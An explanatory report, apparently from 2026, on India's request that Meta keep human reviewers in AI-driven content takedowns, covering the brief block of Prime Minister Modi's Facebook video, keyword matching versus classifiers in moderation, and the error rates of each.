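# India's request that Meta keep human review in AI content takedowns (August 2026)

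## What did the Indian government ask Meta to do?

In August 2026 officials at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which oversees online platforms, told Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, not to let artificial intelligence alone decide which posts to remove. *Need a human touch* (2026), a Business Standard report of 21 August, is the main source for the request. According to the newspaper's sources, the government made the request because it had noticed a lack of human reviewers in Meta's content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a rule. Officials spoke of a "human in the loop", meaning a person who examines a case and can change the outcome, before or after an automated system acts.

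The request followed an incident in late July, when Facebook briefly blocked a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the ministry summoned Meta to explain. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) describes a petition that an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing filed in the Delhi High Court on 25 November against MeitY, the Home Ministry and Meta. The petition challenges India's own mandate for automated blocking, which the ministry now has to answer for in court even though it wants Meta to automate less.

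### Policy removals and legal restrictions

A Facebook post can become unavailable in India for two reasons, and much of the dispute depends on which one applies. In a policy removal, Meta takes down a post that it judges to violate its Community Standards. In a legal restriction, Meta hides a post in one country because of that country's law or a notice from its government, but people elsewhere can still see it.

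Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes what happens when a regulator or other authority objects to something on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta's teams first check the post against the company's own policies. If it breaks one, they act under that policy, for example by removing the post or limiting it to adults. If it doesn't, Meta may still hide it in the country that complained. People take part in these steps, but Meta says that in uncommon cases a country's law may oblige it to "automatically restrict access to content, at scale".

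India appears to be such a country. On 24 July Facebook took down a satirical post about Modi's apparent use of a teleprompter by Shatarup Ghosh, a communist politician from West Bengal. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the post was up for no more than five minutes. The notice Ghosh received attributed the block to "an automated system implemented pursuant to legal requirements" under the IT Rules, India's 2021 regulations on the duties of online platforms.

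A Meta employee can restore a harmless post removed under Meta's own rules, but an employee who reversed a block required by Indian law or an Indian agency would be overruling the state. The officials who talked to Business Standard do not seem to have distinguished between these two kinds of takedown. One of them warned that Meta's approach could bring down any content, even if it broke no law or community guideline.

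### The "pro-Khalistan" post

A senior official who attended the meetings with Meta gave Business Standard one example of a mistaken takedown. A government organisation had posted on Facebook that law enforcement agencies had secured the extradition of "pro-Khalistan fugitives" from certain countries. Khalistan is the independent Sikh state that a separatist movement wants to create in the Punjab region, and India has banned several armed groups that fight for it. The official said Meta's AI systems automatically took the post down because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan", "without the AI system understanding the context", and that human review would have prevented the error.

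An announcement that the police have caught separatists uses much the same vocabulary as a post cheering the separatists on, but any reader can easily tell them apart. According to the ministry, the problem was that Meta had trained its systems to detect only "static" keywords. The officials presumably meant keyword matching, in which words on a fixed list trigger a takedown regardless of the rest of the post.

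The case is weaker as evidence because the official named neither the department nor the countries and dated it only as "recent", so nobody outside the meetings can look up the post. Meta has not said why the post came down. Keyword matching is one possible cause, but an older case suggests another. PressProgress' *Meta Adopted Policy to Censor Canadian Facebook Posts About Assassinated Sikh Leader* draws on emails about Meta's removal of a press release that a Canadian Sikh organisation had posted on Instagram. Rachel Curran, a public policy executive at Meta, passed on the internal explanation that the man the release discussed, Hardeep Singh Nijjar, "was associated with the Khalistan Commando Force", a designated terrorist organisation. On that explanation, Meta removed the release because it named someone linked to a listed group. An announcement naming extradited fugitives could be removed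 under the same rule, even without a list of forbidden words.

A legal restriction is also possible. The Wire reported that on 7 August Facebook and Instagram withheld its posts about a postponed US court hearing in a case about an alleged plot to kill the Khalistani separatist Gurpatwant Singh Pannun. MeitY officials were pressing Meta's engineers for more human oversight the same day. Posts that mention Khalistan can therefore be removed under Meta's rules or withheld under Indian law, and the official's account does not make clear which applied to the department's announcement.

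The claim about "static" keywords also looks too broad. Officials applied it to "all three" of Meta's platforms. If they meant to include WhatsApp, the claim cannot be true of private messages there, which Meta encrypts so that it cannot read them. In the same round of talks, officials complained that automated systems might mistake genuine videos for deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings of real people. A list of keywords could not make that mistake, so Meta must also be using systems that analyze images, as officials assumed in their other complaints.

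Another official criticized X too, saying it restricts any post containing a keyword that its community standards bar. The official said the government was studying cases in which a platform's AI had removed a post over a single word, and added, "We might take some action based on the report." Such action would turn a complaint to one company into a policy for the whole industry. So far this is one unnamed official's remark, and the official didn't specify what the action might be.

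### From one blocked video to a list of demands

Before Meta's executives arrived in Delhi, the ministry and Meta had both raised the idea of extra review, but only for important people. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, gave the news agency ANI an interview about the blocked video on 28 July. ANI's *MeitY Summons Meta Over PM Modi's Post Removal* (2026) quotes him as saying that "what was done was wrong" and reports that the ministry wanted Meta to ring-fence verified handles, that is, to give special protection to accounts whose owners the platform has confirmed. According to government sources cited by NDTV, Meta had itself offered to "ringfence" high-profile accounts. A day later the company wrote to the ministry and promised additional oversight and multiple layers of review for posts by the Prime Minister and other prominent accounts, according to The New Indian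 Express's *PM Modi Facebook post removal* (2026).

The meetings began on Wednesday 5 August. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, led the company's team, which met Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, and Krishnan. Meta apologised for the blocked post and, according to The New Indian Express' *Centre grills Meta; firm's global team apologises for temporary removal* (2026), also acknowledged shortcomings over child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Vaishnaw asked the team to stay another day.

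The government and Meta met for an hour on Thursday. The New Indian Express' *Centre turns up heat on Meta* (2026) reports that the government questioned the company about Instagram's recommendation algorithms, the fairness of its systems and whether its staff understood Indian law. The day before, Vaishnaw had directly asked whether Meta took payment to promote content that could set off public disorder. Government sources said the company admitted to "serious issues".

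In technical talks on Friday, Meta explained how its systems work and what it proposed to do about deepfakes, CSAM and bot accounts, and officials told it to take specific steps and report back on the results, according to *Govt holds technical talks with Meta over deepfakes, harmful AI content* (2026), a PTI story in Telangana Today. By that evening, the demand for human review was no longer limited to prominent accounts. The New Indian Express' *Govt-Meta talks enter technical phase; Centre seeks action on deepfakes, CSAM* (2026) reported that the government had pressed Meta to strengthen human oversight of content moderation in general, particularly through a better understanding of Indian languages and local nuances.

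Business Standard dates the meetings to between 5 and 10 August. Other outlets report meetings on three consecutive days, from 5 to 7 August. On 11 August, Business Today's *Indian govt, Meta to hold another round of talks this week* (2026) reported that the next round was still to come. The discrepancy is small, but no public record resolves it.

The ministry also challenged Meta's right to safe harbour, the protection from liability for users' posts that Indian law gives to neutral carriers. Officials argued that Meta cannot claim this protection because its algorithms choose what each user sees. *After PM Modi post row, Meta faces tough questions on algorithms* (Sharma, 2026) reports this challenge and a demand from Vaishnaw for a corrective action plan.

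### Which demands mean more automation?

Reports over the following days added to the list of demands. Telangana Today's *Government asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026), from the news agency IANS, gives the longest version. Outlook Business (2026) and Outlook India add details about recommendations and languages, and Singh's *Centre directs Meta to curb deepfakes* (2026) adds a demand for speed. ("The Centre" is the usual Indian name for the national government.) Some of these demands would leave fewer decisions to software, but others would be hard to meet without using more of it.

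| What officials asked for | Reported by | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| No takedown solely on an AI decision | Business Standard | Less |
| Human review of suspected deepfakes | Telangana Today | Less |
| No automatic deepfake label for prominent verified accounts | Telangana Today | Less, for a small set of accounts |
| Better grasp of Indian languages and culture | Outlook India | Either: more local reviewers, or better-trained software |
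| No re-uploads of deepfakes already removed | Telangana Today | More |
| No further recommendation of flagged synthetic content | Outlook Business | More |
| Labels on AI-generated videos | The New Indian Express | More |
| Proactive detection and removal of CSAM | Outlook India | More |
| Faster removal of flagged content | Singh | More |

Once Meta has removed a deepfake, anyone who saved a copy can post it again from any account at any time. The practical defence is media matching, in which the platform stores a digital fingerprint of the removed file and compares every new upload with it. Nobody could do that by eye, but a person can still make the first decision, which the software then repeats for each copy. This division of labour is workable, but the software also repeats a wrong first decision.

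The conflict is sharper for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Officials told Meta that such material cannot remain on its platforms, and they wanted mechanisms that find it before a user complains, which requires software. If a person then had to approve each removal, the images would either stay up until someone reviewed them or be hidden by an AI decision alone, which is what officials objected to when they asked for human review. The request's general wording, that content should not come down solely on an AI decision, makes no exception for CSAM, though it is hard to believe that anyone in the ministry wanted human approval for those removals.

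Singh reports that officials also wanted Meta to work more closely with Quick Response Teams in government departments, so that it could find and remove deepfakes and misleading posts in real time. A reviewer has to be on shift and needs a few minutes to understand the context of a post in Bengali or Punjabi.

The accounts differ on how widely the officials meant the request to apply. Business Standard reports that it covers user content in general. Outlook Business describes a human in the loop for "sensitive" cases, in the context of deepfakes. Telangana Today reports a demand to review suspected deepfakes, and to review posts by prominent verified accounts before any enforcement. The Free Press Journal likewise ties the demand to authorised or verified accounts, and reports that someone should examine the content before any decision to remove it. These versions would require very different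 amounts of work from Meta. A modest team could check takedowns that affect ministers, film stars and government departments, but checking every takedown in India would require a new operation on an industrial scale.

The narrow version has broader support, with several outlets reporting it between 9 and 11 August. The wide version rests mainly on Business Standard, with some support from earlier reports about "human oversight of content moderation". The request may have grown during the talks, or different officials may have described it differently to reporters. The "pro-Khalistan" example fits either version, because a government body wrote the post and it had nothing to do with deepfakes.

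### Did officials want new algorithms?

On 8 August two newspapers reported that the government had asked Meta to change its algorithms. Singh, in *The Pioneer*, wrote that MeitY wanted a detailed plan for updating them, with specific changes to slow the spread of propaganda, deepfakes and altered images. Hindustan Times used stronger wording in its headline, *Govt asks Meta to revamp algorithms, curb spread of propaganda* (2026).

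The next day, government sources told ANI that officials had not ordered Meta to "completely overhaul its algorithm", Outlook Business reported. They said the aim was to bring Meta's content rules and enforcement into line with Indian law. Other government sources had already told The New Indian Express that the objective was not censorship.

The sources denied only that the government had ordered a complete overhaul, which leaves open whether it asked for specific changes. In the same briefing, officials insisted that content flagged as synthetic should not circulate through recommendations or keep resurfacing. Meta could not comply with that without changing its recommendation system. Officials most likely did ask for changes to the algorithms, then objected to the word "revamp" after it appeared in a headline next to "propaganda". The government was about to face accusations of censorship,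 so it had reason to insist on the difference between influencing a platform's rules and rewriting its feed.

### How good the evidence is

No one in the government has spoken on the record about the request for human review. Business Standard relied on several unnamed people and said at least two of them attended the meetings. Meta and the ministry had not replied to the newspaper's emails by the time it went to press. No order, advisory or minutes containing the request appear to be public. Whether the request binds Meta is a question of Indian law, but it was reportedly made orally, which is much less formal than a written direction.

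The number of articles also overstates the number of sources. Outlook Business took its account from ANI, and Outlook India took its from India Today. The IANS story in Telangana Today relies on NDTV Profit, and Business Today relies on PTI. All of these accounts come from unnamed people on the government's side. Their agreement is decent evidence that MeitY wanted the public to know it had asked for human review, but much weaker evidence of what Meta heard. It doesn't show what Meta agreed to, since even the company's admission of "serious issues" comes from government sources.

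Such sources can differ from on-record statements, as they did over who apologised for the error with Modi's post. Kaplan said on record that he had apologised to the minister on Meta's behalf. Government sources told PTI that the apology came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and by 11 August Business Today was reporting this as fact. Both men may have apologised, but only Kaplan's apology is supported by a quotation from a named source.

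When the ministry spoke about the talks on 18 August, three days before Business Standard's story on human review, it emphasised CSAM. It said Meta had shown greater sensitivity towards such material after the discussions (Business Standard, *Govt pressure on CSAM prompts Meta to step up action, sensitivity*, 2026). *'Message has gone home'* (Waje, 2026) does not mention human review in its summary of the same "hard talk", which lists CSAM, the labelling of AI content, a planned username feature on WhatsApp and the loss of safe harbour for companies that break the law.

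## Why did Facebook block the Prime Minister's own video?

Meta has called the block an error but has never said publicly what caused it. The best guess from the evidence is that a system for hiding posts in India on legal grounds was dealing with copies of the video and also hid the original. That would be a different kind of mistake from the keyword removals that officials complained about in August.

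### From the protest to the apology

In June and July 2026, Indian students protested over leaked papers for NEET-UG, the national entrance exam for medical colleges. The protests were led by the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical online movement whose name parodies Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party. The anger spread from the exam to jobs and how Modi governs, according to Citizen Digital's *India panel warns Meta over Narendra Modi video removal*.

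Modi replied on 23 July with a selfie video, his first direct address to "Gen Z". He promised fast-track courts and harsher punishment for people who leak exam papers. He posted the video on Instagram, then shared it on Facebook. Outlook India's *Meta Says PM Modi's Facebook Video Was 'Removed In Error'* gives the time of posting as about 11:52 pm. Millions of people watched it. The protest ended on 25 July.

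Facebook blocked the video three days later, in the early hours of Tuesday 28 July. At around 1:25 am, people in India who tried to find out why they couldn't watch it saw a notice about a legal request. Meta had restored the video by about 9 am, when The New Indian Express' *'Far from settled'* (2026) reported it was online again. Most newspapers call the block brief. Estimates range from "over four hours", in the ANI story *Panel Grills Meta Over PM's Post Removal, Cyber Fraud, AI Misuse* (2026), to "5-6 hours", in a parliamentary official's letter quoted in Prokerala's *Meta row* (2026). Neither Meta nor the ministry seems to have published the exact times.

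The ministry summoned Meta's Joel Kaplan the same day. A parliamentary committee questioned the company on 3 August, and Kaplan apologised to the minister in Delhi on 5 August. That day the committee gave Zuckerberg three days to apologise and threatened Meta with the loss of its legal immunity if he didn't. Such a committee can only make recommendations, as The Pioneer's *PM's video removed from FB* (2026) points out.

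Facebook blocked Modi's video after the protest had ended, when millions of people had already seen it. On 28 July, Prokerala's *Meta restores PM Modi's Facebook video, says removal was an error* (2026) gave the protest's full length as 36 days. Some reports nevertheless place the block during the protest. Singh (2026), in *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi’s Facebook post*, wrote that it came "during student protests and a legislative debate". Singh is right about the debate, since the lower house passed the bill on paper leaks the day after the block. The mistake about the protest is understandable, because Modi posted the video while it was still going on, but it makes the block look more political than the dates suggest.

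The four-day gap also suggests that something new happened on the night of 27 July, such as a fresh order or a new entry in a list of files to block. Facebook blocked Shatarup Ghosh's satirical post about the same video within five minutes, and a filter that found a forbidden word or image in Modi's video would probably have acted about as fast. The gap isn't proof, because platforms sometimes rescan old posts, for instance after users report them.

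### What Meta has said about the cause

A Meta spokesperson said on 28 July that the content "was removed in error and has since been restored", in a statement that gave no cause. The phrase "technical glitch", used in many headlines, comes from accounts of what Meta told the government in private. Sources told the news agency PTI that Meta had blamed a glitch in its automated content filters. By 5 August, PTI was calling the filters "AI-powered" in ThePrint's *Meta apologises for temporarily removing PM Modi’s Facebook post* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Meta Apologises To India For Restricting PM Modi's Post* (2026) instead reports that Meta blocked the post inadvertently because of an "operational error".

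A glitch in a filter is a software fault, but an operational error could be a person's, such as an employee pasting the wrong link into a blocking tool. Reporters may have used the two phrases interchangeably, and neither comes with a quotation from a named Meta employee. Kaplan's written statement mentions only "the error restricting PM Modi's post". "Restricting" is more precise than the spokesperson's verb, because Meta uses "restrict" for hiding a post in one country.

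NDTV's *Explained* gives the fullest account, citing unnamed sources familiar with the discussions. According to them, Meta told the government that its filters had been checking "shared versions" of the post and other material about it, and had accidentally hidden the original too. This account is second-hand, but it is the only one that describes a sequence of events. It leaves out what the filters were looking for in those copies.

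### The "legal request" notice

The best evidence about the cause is the notice Facebook showed users, quoted in The Wire's *Government Summons Meta's Global Head of Public Policy*: "The attached media isn't available in your region due to a legal request." Outlook India reports that the notice didn't name the authority behind the request or the legal provision.

The notice mentioned a request and a region, which is the language of a legal restriction. Meta would have had no reason to mention either if it had decided that the video broke its Community Standards. Facebook could have attached the wrong notice to a policy removal, but that would mean both the removal and the notice were mistakes, and nobody at Meta has suggested that.

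The notice doesn't show that anyone asked Meta to block the Prime Minister's video. In February, visitors to The Wire's Instagram page in India saw a similar message for almost two hours after the site posted a parody animation of Modi. Scroll's *Parody animation of PM Modi posted by ‘The Wire’ blocked* reports that the whole account was unavailable. The information and broadcasting ministry told The Wire that it had not explicitly ordered this. Millat Times' *Centre blocks parody animation of PM Modi on The Wire’s social media* says The Wire learned informally that the ministry had asked Meta to block only the cartoon, and that Meta may have restricted the entire account "in error". So a "legal request" notice is good evidence of which system acted, but it can appear on material that no authority named.

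That system was in heavy use in July. The Wire mentions reports that Delhi Police had asked platforms to remove posts and videos targeting the Prime Minister. *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), cites an April report in The Hindu that India had joined the few countries where Meta restricts posts automatically under local law. Meta has also restricted more than 22,000 posts in response to court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians, according to The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. Mocking edits of Modi's selfie video are the kind of content such requests would cover. No published request mentions one, but if a request of this kind did lead to the block, the ministry was demanding that Meta explain something another part of the state had set off.

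### How a block can spread from a copy to the original

An older Indian case shows how Meta's software can apply a decision about one post to another. In April 2023, a Hindu procession in Sambalpur, in the eastern state of Odisha, ended in communal violence. On 16 April, the state's police asked Meta to remove a video of the clash. Meta decided that the post broke the spirit of its rules on incitement, and the next day it added the video to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of fingerprints used to find identical or nearly identical files. The user who had posted the reported video deleted it before Meta could act. But the bank also matched the same video on someone else's page, where it had been up for four days without a complaint, and Meta removed it.

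The Oversight Board reviews Meta's hardest content cases, and its decision *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023) explains why the second user's caption made no difference. Meta had set the bank to remove every copy worldwide, even from news reports and posts that condemned the violence. Meta knew this would also remove harmless commentary, so it gave the affected users no penalty strikes. A majority of the board accepted the blanket removal while the violence lasted but wanted a time limit. A minority thought it was disproportionate from the start.

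Modi's video could have disappeared in much the same way:

1. Someone reposts the video, perhaps with a rude caption or a small edit.
2. An authority tells Meta to hide that copy in India, or an automated filter flags it as unlawful there.
3. Meta stores a fingerprint of the copy. The fingerprint describes the video itself and contains nothing about the caption, the account or who posted it first.
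4. Software compares the fingerprint with other videos on Facebook, including old ones. If the edit was small, the file on Modi's page is a very close match.
5. The software treats every match like the copy, so it hides Modi's post in India and shows the "legal request" notice.

Facebook could have prevented the block at the last step by exempting the Prime Minister's account or having a person check each match on a prominent page. On 29 July, Meta promised extra review for prominent accounts. That would prevent similar blocks on those accounts, but not on the accounts of other people whose videos are copied.

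This mechanism is possible, but Meta has not confirmed it. The Odisha bank enforced Meta's own rules worldwide, even though a police request had prompted the enforcement, but Modi's video seems to have disappeared only in India. The message to Ghosh shows that Meta has an automated system for legal restrictions, but not whether that system uses fingerprints.

"Shared versions" could also simply mean shares of the Facebook post, which usually display the original video rather than a separate copy. The notice's reference to "attached media" fits this reading. If Meta's system tried to hide the video in one share and hid the underlying file by mistake, the video would also have disappeared from Modi's page, without any matching.

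Two kinds of human mistake would also fit the notice. The table compares them with a match and with a removal under Meta's own rules.

| Possible cause | Fits the "legal request" notice? | Fits the four days online? | Fits the account of shared copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter applied Meta's own rules to the video | Only if Facebook showed the wrong notice | Poorly | Poorly |
| Software matched the video to a copy under legal restriction | Yes | Yes, if the restriction on the copy was new | Yes |
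| A Meta employee entered the wrong link or file while carrying out an order | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the order was about a copy |
| An authority listed Modi's own post by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |

The match is the most likely explanation, but mostly because it fits NDTV's account, which comes from unnamed people describing what Meta had told them. Without that account, an employee's slip would be just as likely, and it would fit the phrase "operational error" better. Meta's apology makes a mistake by the authorities less likely, though a company under summons might not want to blame them.

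### What the ministry wanted to know

Speaking for the ministry, Krishnan welcomed Meta's apology but not its explanation. He called the removal "extremely disturbing" and wanted a detailed technical account of how an authorised post from one of the country's highest offices could disappear, according to Open Magazine's *'Technical glitch' isn't enough* (2026). He also planned a technical meeting to establish the cause. By 30 July he was also asking for a policy-level explanation, according to Prokerala's *Govt seeks detailed explanation from Meta over temporary restriction* (2026).

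Officials gave two reasons for calling Meta's answer inadequate. First, according to NDTV, they said a company that relies so heavily on AI moderation cannot excuse itself by blaming a faulty filter, and must show how it will make its systems more reliable. That is fair, because "glitch" describes the result but leaves open whether it could happen again. Second, according to ThePrint, they said the matter involved national security and public order. This is harder to accept, at least for an old video that was missing for a few hours of the night and early morning, and the officials don't appear to have explained the danger.

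The parliamentary committee made the most useful request, which was for the audit trail of the incident and an account of how Meta had restored the post. Mehta (2026), in *'Cannot be dismissed as technical error'*, reports that the committee asked for written responses within ten days. An audit trail is a log of every action on a post. A complete one would show when the restriction began, which rule or order triggered it and whether an employee took part, which would be enough to choose between the explanations in the table.

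If Meta handed over such a log, neither side has released it. On 7 August, Sharma reported that, according to sources speaking after the technical talks, Meta had acknowledged gaps in its "algorithmic mechanisms", a phrase too vague to show what went wrong. Ten days later, after three rounds of talks, the only explanation Outlook Business reported was Meta's description of an inadvertent error. No fuller explanation seems to have come out since.

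### Is the video evidence for the keyword complaint?

The blocked video led to the talks in which officials complained about keywords, but it is a poor example of that problem. Neither side has mentioned a word that could have triggered the block, and the notice points to the legal restriction system. Keywords might have played an indirect part if a filter picked out the mocking copies by their captions before the block spread to the original. Nothing published supports this or rules it out, so the "pro-Khalistan" announcement is still the only support for the keyword complaint.

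The video is better evidence for the broader request that Business Standard reported, that AI should not decide on takedowns alone. Almost anyone who saw the Prime Minister's verified page on a list of videos to hide would have questioned it. But the officials' demand that removed deepfakes stay down would lead to more automatic matching, and so more chances of blocking a file that only looks like a removed one.

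## How can one word get a legitimate post removed?

A single word can get a legitimate post removed if the platform has put that word on a list, or if a trained model has learned to associate it with violations. Meta's documents mostly describe trained models, so the officials who said its AI detects only "static" keywords were wrong about the system as a whole. But some of the Indian cases are hard to explain unless Meta also keeps lists of names for certain purposes.

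### From upload to removal

The simplest check is keyword matching, which flags any post containing a word on a list. It is fast and takes little computing power, and an engineer can add a name to the list within minutes when a riot breaks out. But it ignores the rest of the post. If "Khalistani" is on the list and a newspaper in Punjab posts the headline "Court jails Khalistani gunman" on Facebook, the software flags it just as it would flag a post praising the gunman.

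A classifier can take the other words into account. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* describes classifiers as models that sort posts into categories by their features. To build one, people label thousands of old posts by whether they break a rule, and engineers train the model until its scores fit the labels. It might give the Punjab headline a score of 35% for supporting terrorism. The score has no effect unless it crosses a threshold that someone at the company has chosen.

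Meta can change that threshold without changing the model or the rules. It normally hides posts when its systems estimate at least an 80% chance that they contain hostile speech, such as harassment or incitement. After the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, it lowered the threshold to 40% for parts of the Middle East, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied*, an investigation of Instagram. A comment that scored 60%, which Meta would previously have left up, would then have been hidden.

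A classifier can also end up behaving much like a keyword list, even if nobody wrote one. If nearly every training post that contained "Khalistani" praised violence, the model learns that the word predicts violations, and one mention may push a news headline over the threshold. The newspaper could not tell this apart from a keyword match.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, offer a way to avoid this problem. ECNL (2025), a European legal non-profit, explains that such models learn from vast amounts of mostly unlabelled data and need little extra training for a new task. A platform can give the model a post and the written rule, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. The word "jails" then strongly affects the answer, because the model was trained on millions of sentences about courts and prisons. This takes more computing power per post than a small classifier does,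 so a platform may prefer to use it only on posts that a smaller system has already flagged.

According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to a reviewer. When a new system has low confidence, reviewers make the final decision, and the system learns from it. Meta takes down millions of posts and accounts a day, and according to its *How technology detects violations* (2023), software makes most of those removals without a reviewer.

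### Does Meta's AI detect only "static" keywords?

For years, Meta has described a system more elaborate than a word list. Meta's *The shift to generalized AI to better identify violating content* reports that the company merged separate classifiers for three kinds of violation into one system, which outperformed the old ones. That system detects hate speech, sends it to reviewers and removes it.

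The most recent account, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), was updated in March, five months before the talks in Delhi. It says that newer AI systems can recognize context, regional slang, code words and the meanings of emoji. It reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the officials meant that every automated takedown on Facebook comes from a fixed list, these documents contradict them.

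These are Meta's own accounts, and they don't show what happened to any particular Indian post. The March page describes an experiment that the company was introducing in phases. Meta promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a new system has consistently outperformed the old one, but doesn't name the countries or languages where that has happened. An Indian post in July could easily have gone through an older system.

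On the same page, Meta says that its new tools for catching impostors look at profile details and posting patterns "rather than just matching names", and that user reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%. The comparison with name matching suggests that it played some part in catching impostors before, which slightly supports the officials' case.

The officials may therefore have described the behaviour correctly but got the cause wrong. The cause determines the remedy. An employee can quickly delete a bad entry from a keyword list, but a classifier that repeatedly makes the same error needs new training examples or a higher threshold. Asking Meta to stop using keywords would not correct the classifier.

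### Why a name is weak evidence

The invented posts "Police arrest Khalistani gunman", "Khalistani gunmen ruined my village" and "Khalistani gunmen are heroes" all contain the suspect word "Khalistani", but only the third praises anyone. Software can use the word to identify what a post is about, but can work out very little from it about the writer's attitude.

Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals makes this distinction. Users may not glorify or support the groups and people on Meta's list, but they may report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. Meta has also asked users to make their intention clear, and its default has been to remove posts when they don't. That default is hard on journalists, who learn to keep their opinions, including condemnation, out of news headlines.

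Facebook's removal of posts about Burhan Wani shows how little this distinction can matter in practice. Indian forces killed Wani, a commander of the Kashmiri militant group Hizbul Mujahideen, in July 2016. Facebook removed a post in which the Pakistani actor Hamza Ali Abbasi praised him, according to Dawn's *Silencing Kashmir*. A year later, according to Scroll.in, Facebook removed the cover of the news weekly Kashmir Ink, which featured Wani for an issue about the year since his death. The rule forbids posts like Abbasi's, but the magazine cover looks like ordinary journalism. Facebook also blocked the page of the magazine's sister newspaper for a day.

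Gulf Times' *Facebook under fire for Kashmir censorship* reported that academics, journalists and local newspapers also lost photos, videos and whole accounts after posting about events in Kashmir. All these cases are a decade old, and human reviewers may have made some of the decisions. The cases show that Facebook has long confused news about militants with support for them, but not which technology was responsible.

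Later evidence from the Middle East links removals more directly to the name. According to The Markup, Human Rights Watch found "hundreds of cases" in 2023 in which a neutral mention of Hamas led Facebook or Instagram to remove posts or restrict accounts under the dangerous organisations policy. Instagram user Nabeel Shah wrote that there was no Hamas in the West Bank and that the group was an "excuse". Instagram deleted the message as support for a dangerous organisation and put a strike on his account. Meta admitted the mistake about four months later, only after The Markup asked about it.

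In 2021 Instagram removed posts and blocked hashtags that mentioned Al-Aqsa, the mosque in Jerusalem, after its moderation system mistakenly linked the site with terrorism, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta responds to allegations of Instagram shadow ban for pro Palestine content*. At least one armed Palestinian group has "Al-Aqsa" in its name, so a system that looks for part of the name will also flag worshippers' posts about the mosque.

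### The word "shaheed"

Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. The Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", is also used in Urdu, Hindi and Punjabi. Indians apply it to soldiers who die in service and to Bhagat Singh, the revolutionary whom the British hanged in 1931. Meta used to treat the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, so it removed posts that used it this way, even news reports.

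In an advisory opinion in March 2024, the Oversight Board found that "shaheed" accounted for more removals under Meta's Community Standards than any other single word or phrase. The Board advised Meta to drop the blanket rule and remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another part of the policy or contains a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Meta accepted this approach in July 2024.

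This case weakens the officials' argument that human review would prevent such errors. People at Meta wrote the "shaheed" rule, and a reviewer who applied it faithfully would have removed the same news reports as the software. Human review helps when software misapplies a sensible rule, but if the rule itself treats a word as proof of support, Meta has to change it.

The Board's solution is also harder to automate. Software can find "shaheed" in a caption without interpreting the post, but now it must also work out whether the word refers to a listed person, whether the picture shows a rifle and what the writer says about it.

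### Indian languages and mixed scripts

A word list for India needs far more entries than one for an English-speaking country. People write "Khalistani" in the Gurmukhi script in Punjabi, in Devanagari in Hindi and in Latin letters in both languages, and a computer treats each version as a different string of characters. Latin spellings also vary, because most people who type Hindi in Latin letters follow no standard. In Tamil, grammatical endings attach to the noun, so even a correctly spelled name takes many forms.

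If Meta lists only a few spellings of a word, it misses many posts, but adding more spellings brings in harmless words. "Shaheed" is often spelled "shahid", which is also a common first name. Listing that spelling would flag fans' posts about the Bollywood actor Shahid Kapoor.

Many Indians also mix languages within a sentence, for instance by using a Hindi verb with English nouns. A classifier trained mainly on English may recognise the alarming words "Khalistani" and "gunman" but miss the Hindi verb for "arrested", which makes the post harmless.

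*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) examines why such systems remain weak, using interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Data is scarce, but technology companies also control the data that users produce and invest little in moderation for less profitable markets. Standard methods were designed around English and handle mixed languages and complex word forms badly. The interviews explain why errors are likely in a language such as Tamil, but they don't measure how often errors occur.

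Meta says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The newer systems almost certainly cover every major Indian language, but Meta's March page gives no error rate for Hindi, Punjabi or Bengali. Error rates can differ a great deal between languages under the same rules. An outside audit that Meta commissioned found that the company had censored Arabic posts more heavily than Hebrew ones during the 2021 conflict, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

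Writers can easily avoid a keyword filter. Dooz, a Palestinian news outlet, told The Markup that it puts full stops inside sensitive words and calls Hamas "the Greens", after the colour of its flag. A militant group's supporters can use the same tricks. Keyword matching is then most likely to catch those who spell the name normally because they have no reason to disguise it, such as a government department announcing an extradition.

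### A worked example

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare violation. Suppose 100,000 posts contain a listed word and 2,000 of them break the rules. The other 98,000 are news, jokes, condemnation and police announcements.

A keyword rule removes all 100,000. It catches every violation, but 98% of its removals are wrong.

Suppose a classifier checks the same posts. It catches 90% of the violations, which is 1,800 posts, and wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 legitimate posts, which is 4,900. If Meta removes everything the classifier flags, it takes down 6,700 posts, and 73% of those removals are wrong.

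Meta could respond by raising the threshold. Suppose the classifier then catches 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate posts.

| Method | Violations removed | Legitimate posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 2,000 | 98,000 | 98% | 0 |
| Classifier, first threshold | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% | 200 |
| Classifier, higher threshold | 1,200 | 490 | 29% | 800 |

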